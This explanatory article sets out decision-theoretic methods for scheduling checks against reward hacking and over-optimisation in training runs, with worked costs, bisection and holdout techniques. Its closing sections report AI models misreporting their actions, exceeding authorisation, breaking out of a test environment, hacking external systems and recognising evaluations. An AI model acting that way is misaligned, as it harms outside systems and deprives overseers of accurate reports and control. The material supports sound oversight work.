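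Even with checkpoints, an exploit can break the hardware when a controller trains on a real robot. If each step after onset has a 1 in 200 chance of causing $50,000 of damage, *m* rises by $250 and the best interval shortens to 67 steps. Training in simulation removes this risk, but the robot can still be damaged during a check. The chance of that damage rises with the probability that the controller has diverged, so the more suspect a controller is, the more its check is expected to cost. A slow trial with the robot on a safety harness may be a better first check than a full trial.

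Language-model agents that run commands or use the internet can act on outside systems during training, as happened in a run that OpenAI reported in September 2026. If each step after onset has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident that costs $5 million, this adds $5,000 per step to *m*, and the best interval between checks becomes 25 steps.

Such figures are guesses, but the developer can also use the formula in reverse to find the loss that a planned interval implies:

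m = c / (λh²(1/p − 1/2))

Checking every 10 steps makes sense in the example run only if each step of delay in the alarm costs about $33,000. If that figure seems far too high or too low, the interval is probably wrong.

Average cost may be the wrong basis for decisions about rare disasters, and the developer can instead limit the probability of an incident. If *g* is the chance of an incident per step after onset, the chance of an incident before the alarm is roughly g · h(1/p − 1/2). When *g* is 1/1,000, keeping this chance below 1% requires a check at least every 13 steps.

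Even that ignores the time needed to get results. If raters take 50 training steps to return their scores, the chance of an incident during the wait alone is about 5%, however often the developer checks. To reduce that risk, the developer would have to pause training until the scores arrive, or restrict what the agents can reach and screen their actions before they take effect.

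## Deciding whether another check is worth its price

Checking at regular intervals suits the average run, but as training proceeds the developer learns more about the current run. Another check is worth buying if its result would improve the decision to stop or continue, on average, by more than the check costs. This expected improvement is called the *value of information*.

The method comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Before taking a measurement, one lists its possible results and works out the best decision after each. The measurement's expected value is the average gain from those decisions, weighted by the probability of each result, minus the expected gain from deciding at once. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) developed the same idea, arguing that the value of information depends on what is at stake as well as on probabilities.

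A check therefore has value only if at least one possible result would change what the developer does. Conversely, the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state as a theorem that waiting for free evidence is always better than deciding now if that evidence might change the decision.

The gain from a check can be measured in units other than money. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, a clinic knows that an old drug cures 50% of patients, and a new one has cured 22 of 49. Giving the new drug to 50 more patients would cure an expected 2.3 fewer of them than the old drug would. But the result might show that the new drug is better, and that possibility adds an expected 0.0206 cures per later patient. The trial is worthwhile if the decision will affect more than about 110 later patients.

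### Stop, train on or check

Suppose the example run has reached step 200 without a check. If divergence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting at each step, the probability that the run has already diverged is about 18%. If the run is healthy, continuing to step 389 would gain about $112,000 after computing costs. If it has diverged, those 189 steps would cost $94,500 and add nothing, and the developer would go back to an earlier checkpoint.

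A check costs $2,000, detects the divergence 80% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs. The developer has three options:

- Stop now, for a gain of $0.
- Train on to step 389 without a check, for an average gain of $70,700.
  - If the run is healthy (80%), the developer gains $112,000.
  - If it has diverged (20%), the developer loses $94,500.
- Check and then decide, for an average gain of $79,300 after paying for the check.
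  - After an alarm (20%), the probability of divergence is 80%. Training on would lose $53,200 on average, so the developer stops.
  - Without an alarm (80%), the probability of divergence is 5%. Training on gains $101,700 on average, so the developer trains on.

The check is worth $10,600, more than five times its price.

Continuing to train is better than stopping as long as the probability of divergence is below 54%. If that probability had been 5% before the check, an alarm would have raised it only to 46%, so the developer would have kept training regardless and the check would have been worthless. At 90%, even a check with no alarm would have lowered it only to 65%, so the developer would have stopped either way. The check is worth its price if the probability of divergence beforehand is between about 9% and 83%.

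### Choosing between two saved checkpoints

A formula gives the value of a check when the developer only has to choose between two finished checkpoints. Suppose the developer has saved the example run's checkpoints from steps 400 and 500. Based on earlier runs, the later one is probably better, by an estimated μ = 0.02 units with a standard deviation of τ = 0.06 units. Without a check, the developer would use the checkpoint from step 500.

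A check will move the developer's estimate of the difference. Nobody can predict the direction, but the typical size of the move depends on the number of ratings per checkpoint, *n*:

s = τ² / √(τ² + 2σ²/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of one rating, which is 1 unit. The *pre-posterior standard deviation*, *s*, describes how widely the estimate after the check could vary, as seen from before the check. It is close to zero for a tiny check and approaches τ for a very large one. With u = |μ|/s, the value of the check in units of gold score is

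s[φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u))]

where φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at *u* and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of *u*. The term 1 − Φ(u) is the probability that the check reverses the developer's choice. The formula averages the gain over all possible results, counting zero for those that leave the choice unchanged.

With 400 ratings per checkpoint, *s* is 0.0388 and *u* is 0.515. The check's expected value is 0.0388 × (0.349 − 0.515 × 0.303), or about 0.0075 units, worth $7,500. The check reverses the choice about 30% of the time and gains an average of 0.025 units when it does.

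| Ratings per checkpoint | Value of the check | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $16 | $100 | −$84 |
| 200 | $4,800 | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| 400 | $7,500 | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 1,000 | $10,800 | $10,000 | $800 |

Buying about 400 ratings per checkpoint gives the largest net gain. Buying 200 fewer reduces that gain by about $700, and buying 200 more reduces it by about $400. Learning the exact difference would be worth only $15,300 to the developer, so no check that costs more than that is worth buying.

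Raiffa and Schlaifer show that a fixed cost, such as the cost of organising a rating session, affects whether a check is worth buying but not the best number of ratings to buy. Here, the check isn't worth buying if the fixed cost is above $3,500. If idle processors cost as much as busy ones, pausing the run for seven steps to wait for the ratings would use up the whole gain.

The formula assumes normally distributed scores. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (2023) derives a version for whole-number observations.

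### Why a power calculation asks for more ratings

By a conventional power calculation with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, detecting a difference of 0.02 units takes about 42,800 ratings per checkpoint, which would cost $428,000. Detecting a difference of 0.06 still takes 4,760 ratings per checkpoint and would cost $47,600, three times what perfect knowledge would be worth.

The calculation requires so many ratings because it ignores what a mistake costs. If the checkpoints differ by 0.02 units, choosing the wrong one loses $20,000. If they differ by 0.2 units, the mistake would cost $200,000, but 400 ratings of each would almost certainly prevent it. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians used .05 and .95 out of habit, and compared this to superstition about the number 13.

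The two approaches can also lead to different decisions from the same ratings. With 400 ratings per checkpoint, a developer using the value-of-information approach switches from the step-500 checkpoint to the step-400 checkpoint if the latter's average rating is at least 0.028 units higher. A 5% test requires a lead of 0.116 units. If the developer used that test, the check would be worth only about $3,800, less than its $4,000 price. The test favors the step-500 checkpoint, even though using the step-400 checkpoint would cost the developer nothing extra.

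Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, found a similar gap in marketing, where companies show two versions of a web page to some visitors and then use the better one for everyone else. The cost of testing is the business lost on visitors who see the worse page. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the most profitable test showed each version to 2,284 people, while a conventional calculation gave 18,468.

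The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one. It is still expected to bring 476 more clicks, because when it picks the worse page, that page is usually nearly as good, and because a smaller test leaves more visitors to see the winner. In an advertising example, the conventional calculation gave a sample size of 4.8 million people per group, although the whole population was 1 million. Feit and Berman found that 11,391 per group was best.

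The gap narrows when gold score is worth more. If a unit of gold score in the example run were worth $100 million, the best check would use about 7,500 ratings per checkpoint, slightly more than the 6,850 needed, by a power calculation, to detect a difference of 0.05 units.

### When several checks remain

Calculating the value of the next check alone can understate the value of checking. At step 200, the check was worthless if the probability of divergence was only 5%, because the developer would have kept training even after an alarm. But it could be worth buying if the developer can respond to an alarm by buying a second check with new ratings.

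The first alarm raises the probability of divergence to 46%. A second check is then worth about $31,500, or $29,500 after its price, because a second alarm would raise the probability to 93% and justify stopping. The first check has an 8.75% chance of raising an alarm and making the second check worth buying, so it is worth about $2,600. That is more than its $2,000 price, even though its result alone would never justify stopping the run.

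The same thing happens with small batches of ratings. In the checkpoint example, 10 ratings per checkpoint are worth $16 and cost $100. A developer who considered only the next 10 ratings would never buy any, and would miss the $3,500 net gain from buying 400.

Raiffa and Schlaifer showed that if the developer already prefers one option, the value of a sample grows slowly at first as its size increases, because a small sample is unlikely to reverse that preference. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, credits a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz with the general observation that information may not have diminishing returns. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives an example in which a program that plans one measurement at a time takes none, although taking several would be worthwhile.

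A developer can calculate the average value per rating for batches of several sizes and choose the size with the highest average, as *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends for choosing among laboratory experiments. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that, with many identical alternatives, ignoring some of them completely is often better than measuring all of them equally. A developer with ten similar checkpoints and a small budget may therefore do better to rate only four of them, with more ratings for each.

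Calculating the value of a larger batch can still miss a worthwhile plan. At a 5% probability of divergence, buying both checks at once would cost $4,000 and be worth only $2,800. Buying them one at a time is worthwhile only because the developer usually doesn't need the second check. To find such plans, the developer has to work backwards from the last possible check.

Geng and colleagues do this for a fixed number of checks. They first calculate the lowest expected cost with no checks left, for every probability π that onset has already happened. From those costs they calculate the lowest cost with one check left, then with two, and so on. Banerjee and Veeravalli solve the problem for a run with no fixed end or number of checks. Their equation for the lowest expected cost J, slightly rewritten, is

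J(π) = min{ F(1 − π), Mπ + min[ J(π̃), c(1 − π) + E J(π′) ] }

The outer brackets compare stopping now with continuing to train. F is the penalty for a false alarm, and M is the penalty for each further interval of training after onset. The inner brackets compare skipping the next check with making it, at a price *c* that counts only before onset. π̃ is the probability after the first of Shiryaev's two updates, π′ is the probability after both, and E is the average over possible results. A check is worth making if the expected saving from seeing its result, J(π̃) − E J(π′), is at least c(1 − π).

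In one numerical example, a false alarm is penalized 50 times as heavily as one interval of delay, and a check half as heavily as that interval. The best policy is to skip checks while the probability of onset is below 31% and to stop when it passes 88%.

### If the prior is a guess

These calculations all need a *prior*, the developer's probabilities before the check. If the developer has no good estimate of how often runs diverge, the results may look more precise than they are. The table shows how much the conclusions at step 200 change if the chance of onset is 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 1,000. A chance of 1 in 250 is about the rate in Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted exploits.

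In the table, the developer knows what a healthy model should score at step 200, each check has 400 ratings, and an exploit lowers the score by about 0.12 units. The developer stops whenever the measured fall makes stopping the better choice, rather than using a 5% test.

| Chance of onset per step | Probability of divergence by step 200 | Measured fall that justifies stopping | False alarms in healthy runs | Exploits detected | Value of the check |
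|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 5% | 0.12 units | 0.6% | 50% | $1,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.09 units | 3% | 73% | $11,100 |
| 1 in 250 | 55% | 0.06 units | 11% | 90% | $39,500 |

The check is much more valuable under the pessimistic prior, which justifies stopping after a fall half as large as the optimistic prior requires. A measured fall of 0.08 units would stop the run only under the pessimistic prior, while a fall of 0.15 units would stop it under all three.

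If the prior is uncertain, it is safer to buy the check. In the tree, an unnecessary check wastes $2,000 and occasionally stops a healthy run, while skipping a check when the probability of divergence is really 55% loses nearly $40,000.

There is a similar asymmetry in the prior for two saved checkpoints. If its standard deviation τ were 0.03 units instead of 0.06, no check would be worth its price. If τ were 0.2 units, a check with about 400 ratings per checkpoint would yield about $62,000 net. A developer who can't decide between these values should therefore buy the 400 ratings, since that wastes at most $4,000.

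The best number of ratings changes much less with τ than the value of the check does. It is about 400 per checkpoint when τ is 0.06, 480 at 0.1, 410 at 0.2 and 280 at 0.5. Raiffa and Schlaifer explain that a wide prior means the difference is probably large, and a small sample can reveal a large difference.

Developers can also estimate priors from records of past runs. Feit and Berman used 2,101 earlier website tests to estimate how much click rates vary between pages. Few developers have that many training runs with gold scores, but even a few dozen pairs of checkpoints would show whether 0.03 or 0.2 is closer to the truth. The records are useful only if the new run resembles the old ones, and a new proxy may have an exploit that no earlier proxy had.

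### When to prefer a fixed error rate

A test's false-alarm rate does not depend on how common divergence is, so the developer can promise a rate without asking others to accept a prior. This matters when the people affected by a decision are not the ones who make it.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model by a certain date, and a customer or regulator has to trust that training stopped in time. The developer could choose the optimistic prior in the table and keep training after a measured fall of 0.11 units. The calculation would be correct, but an outsider couldn't tell whether the developer chose the prior to get that answer. A threshold published before the run leaves the developer less room to do this.

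A guarantee to outsiders has to limit the error they care about. A limit on false alarms keeps healthy runs from being stopped, but a customer cares more about not receiving a model that has become worse. To protect the customer, the developer can reverse the test and assume that the new checkpoint is at least 0.1 units worse than a well-measured reference until the ratings show otherwise. For a 5% chance of passing a checkpoint that really is 0.1 units worse, and a 90% chance of passing one that is as good as the reference, the developer needs about 860 ratings, which cost $4,300. If the developer tests several checkpoints, each needs a stricter threshold.

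A developer can combine the approaches by setting the error rate first and then using the value of information to decide when checks are worth making, as Banerjee and Veeravalli do with their two thresholds. However, their false-alarm probability is averaged over the prior, so an outsider who distrusts that prior would need a test whose error rate holds without a prior.

When the developer relies on a prior, outsiders can still assess the decision if they know the range of priors that would lead to it. In the decision tree at step 200, anyone who puts the probability of divergence between 9% and 83% would run the same check, stop training if it raised an alarm, and continue if it didn't.

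## What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the developer usually takes extra measurements to confirm it, then finds the last good checkpoint. Based on the results, the developer decides whether to stop for good, repair the proxy or start again.

If the model can do harm while the developer waits, as agents that can reach outside systems can, the developer should stop the run first and confirm the alarm afterwards. When an agent got out of its test environment in September 2026, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. For other models, pausing makes sense if the processors can do other work in the meantime.

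### Confirming with fresh samples

To confirm an alarm, the developer rates new outputs from both the suspect checkpoint and the reference, preferably on new prompts, and treats the alarm as real only if the new ratings also show a fall. If the two checks' errors are independent, their false-alarm rates multiply, and so do their powers. The table assumes each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

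| Rule | False alarms in a healthy run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 80% |
| Alarm in two checks of equal size | 0.25% | 64% |
| The same, with twice as many ratings in the second check | 0.25% | 78% |
| The same, with a 20% false-alarm rate in the first check | 1% | 92% |

Confirming an alarm with a second check of the same size removes 95% of false alarms but misses one real problem in five. A larger second check recovers most of the lost power, and a looser threshold on the first check more than recovers it. In a healthy run, the looser threshold triggers confirmation after one check in five instead of one in twenty. If confirmation costs $4,000, this raises its average cost per check from $200 to $800.

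The developer should not simply pool the new ratings with the old ones, which look bad partly because only bad ratings raise an alarm. Repeating the 5% test on both batches together confirms about 40% of false alarms, compared with 5% when the new ratings are tested alone. Reusing the reference's old ratings is a smaller mistake of the same kind. If those ratings happened to be generous, they favor the reference in both tests. When the reference has as many ratings as each check, the chance that both tests wrongly flag the suspect is about 1.2% instead of 0.25%.

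A second check that raises no alarm does not rule out divergence. In the decision at step 200, the first alarm raised the probability of divergence from 20% to 80%. A second alarm would raise it to 98%, while a second check without an alarm would lower it only to 46%. Because 46% is just below the 54% at which stopping becomes the better choice, the developer should then run a third check.

### Finding the checkpoint to return to

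Once the alarm is confirmed, the developer knows one good checkpoint and one bad one, and the onset lies between them. *Bisection* finds it by testing the checkpoint halfway between the two. If that checkpoint is good, the onset came later, and if it is bad, earlier. The developer then tests the middle of the half that contains the onset.

In the earlier case, an exploit takes hold after step 600 and lowers the average score from 0.98 to 0.78. Suppose that the reference is from step 400, the developer confirms the alarm at step 800, and the run has saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. The onset could then lie in any of 16 intervals. The developer tests step 600 (good), then 700, 650 and 625 (all bad), and goes back to step 600. These four checks of 400 ratings each cost $8,000, whereas testing all 15 checkpoints between steps 400 and 800 would cost $30,000. Bisection over *N* intervals takes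 log₂N checks, rounded up. Searching the whole run would take six checks, and saving checkpoints twice as often would add one more.

Noise makes the binary search less reliable, because a single wrong answer permanently sends it into the wrong half. Suppose the developer calls a checkpoint bad if its average rating is more than 0.1 units below a well-measured reference. With 100 ratings per checkpoint, each answer is wrong 16% of the time, so the chance that all four are right is 50%. With 400 ratings, each answer is wrong 2.3% of the time, and the chance that all four are right rises to 91%.

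*Probabilistic bisection*, which Michael Horstein devised in 1963 for sending messages over noisy lines, allows the search to recover from a mistake. The developer starts by giving each of the 16 intervals a probability of 6.25%. If a check of 100 ratings finds step 600 good, the eight later intervals rise to 10.5% each and the eight earlier ones fall to 2%. The developer then checks the point with half the probability on each side, which is near step 675 rather than 700. If later results contradict the first one, the earlier intervals regain their probability. The search needs roughly ten checks of 100 ratings, which cost about $5,000 in total.

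#### Exploits and slow declines

Bisection also assumes a clear onset. In Wang and colleagues' three-part-format run, reasonable definitions put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443, so searching for the exact 25-step interval would be wasted effort. The developer should go back to before the earliest candidate.

If the developer can recognise an exploit, the share of outputs that contain it is a better signal than the average score, which can look normal while the exploit is still rare. Finding no exploits in 299 outputs gives 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. The training logs already contain thousands of outputs, so a program or a model judge can search them without human ratings. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, answers and scores in a run's logs and looks for the onset of hacking.

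When the score declines slowly, the developer cannot tell from a single score which side of the peak a checkpoint is on. On Gao and colleagues' curve, the example run scores about 0.91 at both step 300 and step 730. The developer can instead rate a few widely spaced checkpoints and choose the best, since the curve is flat near its peak.

### Measuring the winner again

Returning to the checkpoint with the highest score is sensible, but that score is partly luck, as is the best score so far during a run. Suppose the developer rates ten checkpoints from steps 300 to 750, with 100 ratings each. On the slow curve, their true scores lie between 0.89 and 1.00, with an average of 0.96. The highest measured score will typically be about 1.12, which is above every checkpoint's true score.

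The likely true score of the winner is

average + (measured score − average) · τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores and *s* the standard error of each measurement. Here τ is about 0.037 and *s* is 0.1, so the fraction is 0.12. A measured lead of 0.16 units over the average corresponds to a real lead of about 0.02, and the winner's true score is probably near 0.98.

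If the developer records 1.12 as the new reference, a later checkpoint with a true score of 1.00 will seem to have fallen by 0.12 and may set off another alarm. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs fresh ratings, just as a new reference does during the run. A developer with more money can buy 400 new ratings for each of the top three checkpoints and choose among them. If the three are equally good, the highest of the new averages will still be about 0.04 too high, so the developer needs one more fresh sample before publishing a score.

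### Stop, repair or restart

If ground-truth scores decline slowly near the expected peak, the developer can stop training for good and keep the best checkpoint. If the model exploits the proxy early, while much of the possible gain remains, the developer can repair the proxy by closing a loophole or retraining the reward model on new ratings, then resume from a good checkpoint or restart from the beginning.

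Resuming from step *s* saves $500 × *s* in the example run. But the checkpoint may already have picked up habits that the repaired proxy doesn't remove. If *f* is the probability that this happens, and *W* is what the developer spends before noticing and restarting anyway, then resuming is cheaper when

f < 500s / (500s + W)

With *W* at $100,000, the limit is one third at step 100 and two thirds at step 400. Restarting is more attractive after an early alarm because it discards less training.

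#### Retraining the reward model over several rounds

The most direct evidence on whether a model can recover from over-optimisation comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They simulated a developer who repeatedly collects new comparisons, retrains the reward model and trains the language model against it. The language model had 410 million parameters, the reward models mostly had 70 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair, and the language model trained for 6,000 steps against a reward model fitted to those labels. Wolf and colleagues repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

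One study compared ways of using old data and different starting points for each round. The proxy-gold gap narrowed over the rounds and the gold score rose, though the gains faded after about three rounds. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only those from the latest round or a sample of constant size. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances with the settings that restarted the language model. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every setting.

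Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original model, before any reinforcement learning, was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest model instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They also tried starting the next round from an average of the weights of a round's starting and final models. Scores then improved steadily, but the runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover. The researchers suspect that larger reward models would close some of the remaining gap, and a 160-million-parameter reward model did noticeably help this method.

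The result is a good argument against repairing the proxy and continuing training from the model that raised the alarm. It is weaker evidence about resuming from a checkpoint saved before onset, because the latest model in these experiments had always completed its 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues say that stopping early matters more when a round does not begin from the original model. They used one small language model, and their "raters" did not get tired or change their minds.

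They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, not just their averages. In every round, the distributions diverged again at high KL distances. A retrained proxy can therefore match the gold score on average and still incorrectly score the high-scoring answers that training favours. Before training further, a developer should test a repaired proxy on such answers, including the ones that exploited the old version.

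### How a check wears out

Every decision based on a fixed set of test data carries some information about those data into the run. If a developer uses the same 400 rated examples to choose a checkpoint, then a penalty, then a repaired reward model, the surviving model is one that happens to do well on those 400. Ten yes-or-no decisions distinguish at most 2¹⁰ possible outcomes. The highest of 2ᵏ equally good averages is too high by at most about

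σ √(2k ln 2 / n)

which is 0.19 units for k = 10 decisions and n = 400 ratings. This is a worst case, and new outputs on old prompts carry over only the part of the luck that comes from the prompts. Still, 0.19 units is as large as many of the falls that a check is meant to detect. The formula also shows why it helps to tell the training team only whether there was an alarm. A precise score, broken down by prompt, carries much more information than one yes or no.

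The gold ratings lose their value as a check much faster if they are used to train the proxy, which is tempting after an alarm because the ratings that exposed the problem are exactly the ones the reward model lacks. Once the proxy has learned them, its agreement with the raters on those outputs is no evidence of agreement elsewhere. The four-step estimate from the discussion of sample size used 200 human ratings to correct an automated average of 1.40 by −0.40. If the automated scorer had memorised those ratings, the correction would shrink to about zero and the estimate would be about 1.40 instead of 1.00. The proxy also learns the raters' mistakes, and as training exploits them, the gold score rises too, as it did when raters became easier to mislead.

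Wolf and colleagues used separate prompts to collect comparisons, train the language model and measure it, with 2,000 unseen prompts for measurement. But the same gold model labelled the comparisons and scored the results, which is reasonable when the gold model defines the truth. With human raters, the same design would hide any consistent error by the raters.

#### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have found ways to slow the wear. Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, describe a method called Thresholdout. The analyst has a working set to explore freely and a *holdout*, a set of data kept back for testing, that only a program can read. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new model:

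1. The program calculates the answer on both sets.
2. If the answers differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the answer from the working set. The analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout's answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the holdout is retired.

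The noise in Thresholdout's answers keeps any single example from having much influence on them, so the analyst cannot fit a model to the holdout's peculiarities. In one simulation, the labels were coin flips that no model could predict. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout to help choose 500 variables got an apparent accuracy of more than 60%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed near the true 50%.

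That holdout had 10,000 examples. An estimate from 400 human ratings is already imprecise, and the method adds noise to it, so the method is better suited to hidden tests or a gold reward model.

#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in competitions that rank entries on a hidden test set. An entrant can submit random guesses, keep the submissions that score above 50%, flip every guess in the others, and combine them all by majority vote. With 400 test labels and 100 submissions, the vote scores about 65% on the leaderboard and 50% on new data.

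Blum and Hardt's mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. In one version the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two entries, measured on the same examples. Random guesses rarely beat the old best by that much, so the entrant learns little from them. A developer can apply the same rule by replacing the reference checkpoint, and revealing the new checkpoint's score, only when the new checkpoint wins by at least that margin. Blum and Hardt's guarantee covers only the best score so far, and its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of test examples, so a few hundred examples give little formal protection.

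#### Separate pools

Neither method corrects for a rater's bias or protects a check whose labels have been used to train the proxy. The simplest way to keep those labels separate is to divide the prompts before the run into one pool for retraining the proxy, another for deciding when to stop, and a third for a single test of the final model. Prompts about the same document belong in the same pool. Where possible, each pool should have different raters, so that the proxy doesn't learn the habits of the people who will later judge it.

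Ratings should move only from stopping to training. The developer can use stopping ratings for training, but then has to replace them with ratings on new prompts. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons per round, which would cost $5,000 at the example run's price, the same as ten training steps, so the developer can afford to buy them separately.

When the developer replaces a worn check, it needs to score the reference again on the new version. According to the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) did this on 22 September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the same model's results on the new versions.

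A repair also needs a test other than the one that prompted it. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, found that an early variant without separate safety filters rarely refused requests in one of its benchmarks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task. The retest confirms that the change worked on that task, but refusals on a different set of requests would be stronger evidence that it works in general.

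### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Some alarms come only at the end of development. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

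The Wall Street Journal described the model as more deceptive than its predecessor and said that it sometimes misreported its actions. Jain told the newspaper that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the evaluations' names, sizes and results, an outsider can't judge how clear the decline was or whether OpenAI confirmed it on fresh samples.

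Mint adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised action. A proxy that rewards finished tasks could increase both persistence and unauthorised action, but this is a guess, because these accounts describe the finished model and not its scores during training.

GPT-6 Astra also shows the danger of relying on one test. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, the company built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rate of 0% for the new model and 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without production safeguards. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks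 in simulation. A developer who measured overreach only with OpenAI's evaluation would have seen a perfect score and missed the problem.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI trained Astra from GPT-6.1 or went back to an earlier model, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't report which.

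The fault that Jain described may not have gone away entirely. In the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, so an unchanged score on those evaluations is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour.
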